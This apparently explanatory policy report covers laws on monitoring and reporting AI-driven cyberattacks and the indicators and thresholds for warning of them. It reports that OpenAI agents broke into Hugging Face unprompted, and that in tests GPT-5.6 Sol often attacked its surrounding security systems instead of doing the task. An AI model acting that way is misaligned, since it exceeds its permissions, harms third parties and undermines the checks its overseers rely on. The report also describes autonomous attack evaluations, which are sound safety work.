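The order is poorly suited to attacks that AI agents carry out without instructions. The main computer crime offences require someone to access a computer intentionally or to send harmful code knowingly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had not told them to. A prosecutor would have to show that a person intended the access, and careless supervision of an agent is not intent. Victims may have a better chance with a civil claim for negligence.

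### Sharing clues between companies

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their own systems for security purposes and share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and the government, despite other laws that would normally restrict this. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the address of an attacker's server or the way an intruder exploits a flaw. The act shares the initials CISA with the cyber security agency, which has confused some of the debate in Congress.

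Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies that follow the law's rules can't be sued for sharing information about cyber threats. They are also protected from antitrust claims, which could otherwise worry rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Before sharing the information, companies must remove personal details that they know aren't directly related to the threat.

The fingerprint of the group's malware would clearly count as an indicator, but the whole conversation would not, because most of it isn't needed to identify the threat. A single prompt is harder to classify, although one that shows how the group gets past a model's safeguards might qualify. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that existing definitions could arguably cover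 much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add terms for newer problems, such as copying a model by questioning it at length.

The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since passed short extensions. The latest runs until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the law to 2035 and add a definition of AI. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked any long renewal that doesn't also stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that, on 2 December, negotiators were still working on the defence bill and party leaders were considering combining it with a government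 funding bill.

If the law lapsed again, companies could still share much of the same information, but with more legal risk. Daniel hasn't seen much change among existing members during the year of uncertainty, but he suspects that it has discouraged new organisations from joining. That would be a loss for AI companies that have only recently begun to track attackers.

### Foreign intelligence

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. A special court approves the general procedures once a year. Analysts choose the targets, and the government gives a company an identifier, such as an email address, whose communications the company must hand over. Agencies use this power on hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).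 This is not bulk collection in the strict sense, because analysts have to select each target.

The NSA could target the extortion group's account with an American AI company if the group is in Russia and the agency expects to obtain foreign intelligence. A gang that attacks hospitals or works with Russian spies would be a stronger candidate than one that extorts food wholesalers. Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that US officials credit the program with insight into ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure. The statute takes its definition of a service provider partly from the Stored Communications Act, so a chatbot company covered by one law is very likely covered by the other.

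Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but the court's existing approval lets collection continue until 17 March 2027. Companies still have to comply, and KIOS puts the penalty for refusing at $250,000 a day. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He worried that companies might start to refuse. Senator Mark Warner thought a renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill, while Senator Dick Durbin doubted that it could pass at all.

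Section 702 can't be used to target anyone inside the United States, or an American anywhere. If one member of the group were in Ohio, the agencies would normally need a court order to target that person. The NSA has no police powers, although it can pass evidence of a crime to the FBI. The NSA's classified tests under Executive Order 14409 give it access to AI models but not to their users.

Foreign hackers can avoid NSA surveillance by renting servers in the United States. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, told senators in 2021 that hackers did this because his agency couldn't monitor domestic networks. The FBI can monitor them, but it first needs a reason to look at a particular server and usually a warrant or court order.

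Outside the United States, American agencies can collect data in bulk under executive orders, and a 2022 order lists cyber security threats among the permitted purposes. Because customers' connections to AI companies are encrypted, an agency tapping a cable would normally see when the group contacted the company and how much data it sent, but not the prompts. To read the prompts, the agency would need the company's help, access to one of the group's machines, or a way to break the encryption.

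### Who rented the server

Requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities would make rented servers less anonymous. In January 2021, Executive Order 13984 required the Commerce Department to propose such a rule for foreign customers. The rule it proposed in January 2024 would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify each foreign customer's identity and record their name, address, payment and contact details, and IP addresses. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyber attacks.

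No final rule appears to have followed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting requirement, but the identity checks rest on the earlier order from his first term.

The proposal covers services on which customers can run software they choose. A group that rented American chips to run GLM-5.3 would have to identify itself, but a group that typed prompts into ChatGPT probably wouldn't, because it can't install anything there. The group could avoid identifying itself by renting from a company in another country or using a stolen identity, though a false identity still leaves records that investigators can compare with other cases. Neither Britain nor the EU has a general rule like this for cloud customers.

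### Britain

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 leaves less doubt than American law about whether it covers chatbots. It defines communications to include signals sent "between a person and a thing", which describes a prompt to a model rather well. It also defines a telecommunications operator broadly enough to include companies that help people create or store communications, so a chatbot company can be covered without resembling a telephone company. A court could still decide that a particular service falls outside these definitions.

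The Act makes it an offence to intercept communications without lawful authority. An AI company that reads prompts sent to its own service isn't intercepting them in the ordinary sense, because it is the recipient. Data protection law constrains the company more. It needs a lawful reason to process personal data, normally a legitimate interest that the customer's rights don't outweigh. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of recognised interests, including detecting and preventing crime, that don't have to be weighed against those rights. The company must still show that the processing is necessary, so reading every conversation would be much harder to justify than reading those a classifier has flagged. It can also rely on the crime prevention interest to alert the police about the wholesaler.

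British police can ask a judge for an order to produce stored material. A small group of agencies, including the National Crime Agency and the intelligence services, can apply for a warrant to intercept communications. These warrants usually need approval from both a minister and an independent judicial commissioner. The evidence is usually held in the United States, and an agreement in force since October 2022 lets British authorities send orders in serious crime cases directly to American companies. They can't use the agreement to target Americans or people in the United States.

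The law on bulk collection is clearer in Britain than in America. GCHQ can obtain a warrant to intercept communications in bulk if the main purpose is to collect those sent or received by people outside the British Islands and national security is one of the grounds. The extortion group's prompts from Moscow would qualify. GCHQ needs a further, targeted warrant to pick out and read the messages of someone known to be in Britain. Encryption limits what it can read under either warrant.

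### The European Union

EU data protection law also lets companies use a legitimate interest as grounds for processing personal data, and its preamble mentions network security and reporting possible crimes to the authorities as such interests. But in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a private company such as Meta can't, in principle, justify processing people's data by an interest in helping the police catch criminals, because that has nothing to do with its business. The preamble and the ruling can be reconciled if a company monitors to protect its own service and reports the individual crimes it finds. A company that stored everybody's conversations in case the police wanted them would have a weak legal argument.

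Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act stops governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity. Companies may still do so voluntarily. It is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary. Storing a customer's uploaded files looks like ordinary hosting, but the model writes its replies itself. If the Act doesn't apply, Article 8 doesn't stop a government from ordering an AI company to monitor conversations, though the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still limit such an order.

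If the company does count as a host, Article 18 requires it to tell the authorities when it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Like the American emergency exception, this duty would fit an attack on a hospital better than one on the wholesaler, but in the EU the report is compulsory.

Since 18 August 2026, police in one EU country have been able to use an EU-wide order to demand data directly from a provider's representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. An order for the contents of messages needs a judge's approval. The regulation behind these orders covers a service that stores or processes data for its users only if storage is a defining part of the service, so companies may dispute whether a chatbot's saved history is enough to qualify.

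Each country still largely sets its own rules for intelligence collection. The EU court has allowed governments to make communications companies keep everyone's traffic data only for a limited time and only when national security faces a serious threat.

### Who has to report

Officials may also learn of a conversation when a company has to report an incident that resulted from it. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets a deadline of two days for reporting infrastructure disruption and five days for reporting serious breaches of the model's own security.

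An incident counts if the AI system led to the harm directly or indirectly, which probably covers an attack that a criminal ordered. But the developer must know about the harm, and it may see only the commands. The definition would usually exclude a failed attack or an agent that the safeguards stopped in time, so it has no clear equivalent to the near-misses that the American agencies ask developers to report.

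The victim's duty to report is more precise. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, food wholesalers with at least 50 employees must report significant cyber incidents. An EU firm the size of our wholesaler would have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. It would have to say whether the attack seems malicious and whether it could affect other countries, but would not have to say whether the attacker used AI.

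American reporting duties are narrower. A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure operators to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but the duty depends on detailed rules that CISA postponed into 2026. California requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those incidents involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so a developer that knew its model had helped ruin one wholesaler would probably not have to report it.

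### The argument over wider monitoring

Governments would learn more about AI misuse if companies had to scan every conversation and report suspicious ones, but this would raise privacy concerns. Suarez and Mieczkowski point out that a prompt is often a paragraph in which someone reasons aloud and reveals a motive, while a search is only a few words. Security researchers also describe unpatched flaws in their prompts, so a government archive of suspicious conversations would be a valuable target for the attackers it was meant to catch.

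Past surveillance gives critics further reason for distrust. FBI analysts improperly searched Section 702 data for information about Americans, including people connected with the Capitol riot and the 2020 racial justice protests, according to the Associated Press. Starks (2026), in *Don't put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill*, reported that more than two dozen groups wrote to congressional leaders in November to oppose renewing the law through the defence bill. In their letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, the groups cite searches concerning 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also warn that AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data at scale, so people are no longer protected by having too many records for anyone to read.

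Officials reply that they have since reduced improper searches, and that requiring a warrant for each search of Americans' messages would be slow and legally unnecessary. Delay is a serious concern when an intruder can gain privileged access in under three hours. The 35 business associations that want the information-sharing law renewed similarly argue that defenders can keep up only if they share information quickly, and that companies will hesitate to share it without legal certainty.

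The two sides are partly talking about different data. To stop the group's next attack, another company mostly needs the group's server address, malware fingerprint and account details. Sharing these reveals little about innocent people, so the case for renewing the 2015 law is much stronger than the case for giving the government everyone's prompts. Requiring companies to report every automated alert to the police would be especially hard to defend, because almost everyone reported would be innocent.

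Investigators sometimes need the conversation itself, for instance to prove who gave an agent its orders. When they have a suspect, they can usually get it with a warrant and a preservation request. Cases without a suspect are harder, but a reverse search for a rare piece of malware intrudes on far fewer people than general scanning. Neither search would find a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, and tighter monitoring of commercial services would give more groups a reason to do so.

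## Combining the indicators into a warning

No government can watch every attacker, so officials have to judge the danger to firms like the food wholesaler from partial evidence. The table lists the main indicators, some of which are available within weeks and others only after months.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds it | How late it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of isolated hacking task a model can complete | AISI | Months, with no new estimate since mid-2026 | The limits of the best models, and attacks with many steps |
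| Range results | Whether an agent can attack a whole simulated network | AISI | Weeks after the test, sometimes months after the model's release | Human defenders and other kinds of network |
| Cost per successful attack | Price of the tokens for one success, including failed attempts | AISI | With the range results | Getting in, staying hidden and collecting the money |
| Zero-days found | Unknown flaws that a model discovers | AI companies and software developers | Weeks or months, until a repair is ready | Severity, and how much code the model searched |
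| Uplift | How much better people hack with a model | Researchers who run trials | No randomised trial of a 2026 model has appeared | Criminals with months of practice |
| Open-weight lag | Months until an open model matches a closed one | AISI, CAISI and private testers | After the open model's release | Later training by private users |
| Company bans | Accounts that a company caught | AI companies | Often months | Open models, stolen keys and competitors' services |
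| Confirmed incidents | Attacks that someone noticed and reported | Victims, operators, the NCSC and the FBI | Days to months | Unnoticed attacks, and often whether AI was involved |

Counting the indicators that have risen would exaggerate the evidence, because some come from the same tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy and its cost per success both come from the same 12 runs on one network, so the misconfigured router could have distorted both. Better results on AISI's range are more convincing if victims also report more attacks, since a fault in the range can't affect a victim's logs.

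If cyber range results rise but reported incidents don't, attackers may not have the best models yet, or victims may not be noticing attacks. The open-weight lag helps test the first explanation. A government could test the second by asking investigators to search a random sample of company networks for intruders.

Incidents can also rise when no model has set a new record in laboratory tests. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that, in the attacks the NCSC has seen since September, intruders combined agent frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch story, says the attackers looked for weak passwords and exposed systems. They didn't need known, unpatched flaws. A government that watched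 only the most capable models could easily have missed these attacks. The release of a free, easy-to-use attack framework probably deserves its own row in the table.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, also argues that testing models without the software and tools around them understates the risk. Its Cyber Weapon Index ranks models by their ability to attack. The ranking is easy for a minister to read, but it can't show whether the danger comes from better exploits, lower prices or wider access, and each of these needs a different response. The index also dates quickly, and Booz Allen has already had to add tests that replace some of the original rankings. The company sells cyber security services to the US government, so it would benefit from the extra spending on attack and defence that it recommends.

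### Thresholds

A threshold commits someone to act when a measurement reaches a certain level. Choosing it in advance matters because a company with a launch next week has a strong reason to argue that a worrying result isn't so bad.

The Frontier Model Forum describes four kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, which is easy to count but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold is an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm, which is closer to what officials care about but very hard to estimate. A capability threshold is based on something the model can do, and an outcome threshold on how much the model would help bring about a particular harmful scenario. For hacking, companies mostly use capability thresholds, which usually cover models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and models that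 can attack from start to finish by themselves.

The wording differs a lot. The table paraphrases four thresholds from the Forum's February 2026 report and adds OpenAI's highest level.

| Company | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
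| Google DeepMind | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Taking over a company network that follows best practice, without human help (one of three outcomes) |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

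If each company had to judge GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy by its own wording, Meta could argue either way, because it gives full patching as an example of best practice and Zero Energy lacked recent updates. Amazon would need to know how much the model helps a moderately skilled person, which AISI didn't measure. The Forum accepts that companies haven't agreed on what counts as "significant" help or state-of-the-art security, or on how much evidence is enough. It also notes that most thresholds concern unskilled attackers and barely cover expert groups, such as those working for states, which could do the most harm.

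### High and Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as having "High" cyber capability for the first time. A High model removes obstacles to hacking on a large scale, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI's safety report for the model describes the decision as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out.

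On 1 September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, this time with much more direct evidence. It cited the perfect ExploitBench score, its own test on 20 newer browser flaws, and attacks that Astra had developed against one hardened browser and one hardened operating system.

Two targets aren't strictly enough to show that a model can break into "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to extrapolate. That seems reasonable, because full proof would require the model to develop attacks on many systems that people depend on. Zero Energy later provided evidence for the other part of the definition, because the agents received only a general goal and had to find their own way through a protected network. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical.

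OpenAI acted before the final decision. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release after concluding that the model *might* be Critical, and it kept some larger training runs on hold until 28 August. Both the Critical threshold and the Hugging Face break-in contributed to these delays.

OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if it has stronger safeguards, and the company judged that Astra's were good enough. Part of its evidence came from tests in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. When run without the public service's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. AISI's supply-chain test, published later that month, conflicted with this result, which makes it much less reassuring.

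OpenAI set the threshold, chose the tests and judged the result. A government that wants a warning trigger that doesn't depend on the developer has to run its own tests on the model, as the NSA does for covered frontier models.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Engadget reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range. The Astra models came out in September and November, and The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as saying that the range "was solved the first time we used it".

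The forecast failed, but it wasn't quite as bad as it looks. AISI was presumably forecasting for the range it meant to build, without the router error that let the models skip the first break-in. Nobody knows whether the Astra models would have solved the intended version.

AISI estimated that the doubling time for hacking tasks was 8 months, and later 4.7 months, but the best models of spring 2026 also outpaced both estimates. These misses all reflect the same burst of progress, so they aren't independent. Outsiders can't tell how many of AISI's forecasts were right without a full list of them.

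A government could respond by assuming faster progress in its next forecast. That would help, but officials also need to know how long their defences take to build. Suppose that replacing vulnerable systems across the public sector takes 18 months, and that officials want to finish before models can do hacking tasks that take an expert 60 hours. They should start when the time horizon reaches

60 hours ÷ 2^(18 ÷ doubling time in months).

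| Doubling time | Horizon at which to start an 18-month job | Horizon at which to start a 9-month job |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 12.6 hours | 27.5 hours |
| 4.7 months | 4.2 hours | 15.9 hours |
| 2.9 months | 49 minutes | 7 hours |

The last row uses the illustrative doubling time for large token budgets. If progress is that fast, an 18-month programme has to begin when models can barely complete one-hour tasks, and few ministers would fund it on that evidence. Halving the programme's length makes the decision much easier and helps whichever doubling time is right, so faster procurement may be more useful than a better forecast.

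Always assuming the fastest trend would be a mistake too, because organisations stop listening after several false alarms. How much evidence officials need should depend on what they are asking organisations to do. If the wholesaler can replace its remote-access server for £40,000, and a ransomware attack would cost it £1 million, the replacement pays for itself if it cuts the chance of an attack by more than 4 percentage points. Turning on multi-factor authentication costs far less, so officials hardly need a forecast to justify it.

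Forecasts would also be more useful with dates and probabilities. AISI could give a range a 70% chance of surviving until January. If ranges with that rating survived only 40% of the time, officials would know how much to discount the next forecast. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from November 2026, warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. That forecast would still hold if an attack came next week, but it gives a hospital little help in deciding what to fix by the spring.

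### From Zero Energy to the wholesaler

AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published the result 18 days later, on 1 December. NCSC issued its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the same day. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh advised organisations in it to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

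Following Haigh's advice, the wholesaler would first find out which of its machines face the internet and who is responsible for each. It would put the remote-access server behind a company VPN or login system and install patches within hours, not days. If nobody can patch or monitor the server, the wholesaler should replace it or take it offline, and until then assume that an intruder may already be inside. Haigh also recommends passkeys, protected administrator accounts, tested backups and practice at recovering from an attack.

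The deadline of hours makes sense, since a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned public information into a working browser exploit in only eight hours.

Zero Energy supports the advice to protect administrator accounts and watch for intruders moving between machines. It is weaker evidence for reducing internet exposure, because the models started with a connection to the internal network. The evidence for that advice comes mainly from real incidents. According to ITPro, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services.

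Haigh told organisations that the advice was not new but had become more urgent, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A firm that has ignored the same list for five years may ignore it again, and the post doesn't oblige anyone to act. Specific messages are harder to ignore, such as those the NCSC's Early Warning service sent to 8,500 organisations about suspected compromises in the year to August 2026. The agency could check whether the December advice worked by measuring how quickly organisations patch the servers it can see from the internet.

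### The American clearinghouse

When a model finds a flaw in the wholesaler's remote-access software, a repair is more useful than a general warning. GOLD EAGLE, the US clearinghouse for software flaws, deals with this part of the problem.

In general, a clearinghouse collects reports from many finders, removes duplicates, checks which flaws are serious and passes them to the people who can repair them. This filtering matters more when models find flaws, because several companies may send the same volunteer maintainer hundreds of reports in a week. The maintainer still has to write the repairs, so a clearinghouse without money or engineers for repairs may only organize the backlog.

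A clearinghouse could also compare companies' findings to estimate how many flaws remain unfound, an indicator that no single company has. Suppose one company's model finds 90 flaws in a program, another's finds 60, and 18 appear on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the program contains about 90 × 60 ÷ 18 = 300 flaws that such models can find. Together the companies have found 132, leaving 168 that someone else could find. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. Similar models tend to find the same flaws, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

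The overlap is also a warning, because if the second model independently found a fifth of the flaws the first model found, an attacker with a comparable model could probably find many of them too. Developers would then have less time to repair them than they might think. The clearinghouse's list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a spy, so it has to be better protected than most of the software it lists.

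### The CNAS proposals

In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published proposals to help the US government notice such dangers earlier. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, call this "situational awareness", the ability to monitor new AI capabilities and understand what they mean for national security. They recommend four main steps:

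- make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks;
- give CAISI enough money for the job;
- pass a law to protect people in AI companies who report dangers;
- prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, in case voluntary arrangements fail.

They also want ready-made plans for different emergencies, regular reports to Congress, and reviews after serious incidents. Protecting whistleblowers could give officials the earliest warning, because a company's staff may see what a model can do months before any outside tester does.

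The government has since taken a different approach to hacking. Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the decision about covered models, and officials have kept the testing framework secret. The intelligence agencies can use a classified measurement to prepare for an attack, but the wholesaler can't act on it.

One objection to the CNAS plan is its cost. At the median price, the 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs cost about $2,000 in tokens, so most of the money would go to people who design tests and keep them secure. CAISI's reported budget is $10 million. Egan and colleagues cite expected AI investment of up to $320 billion by four American companies in 2025, 32,000 times as much. Even a budget as large as AISI's, about eight times CAISI's, would be cheap if it helped prevent a few large ransomware attacks. A harder objection to answer is that a bigger CAISI might mostly repeat tests that the NSA and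 the companies already run. It would add more if it published its results.

Staffing is a more serious problem, because even with more money, governments can't quickly train experts in both hacking and AI. Most existing experts work for a handful of companies that can pay more than a government. AISI partly eased the shortage by hiring SpecterOps to help build Zero Energy, but a contractor may also want work from the companies whose models it tests.

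The government would still depend on AI companies for access. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary sharing to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from openness. Even when a company cooperates, access can vary between agencies. After Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had access to the model but CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, did not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

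A law letting the government demand access would reduce this dependence, but Congress would have to pass it. The government can gather evidence from tests of open-weight models and reports from victims without a frontier developer's permission. It could spend more on both now, by testing each major open-weight model within days of its release and by paying for investigators to examine attacks on firms that can't afford their own.
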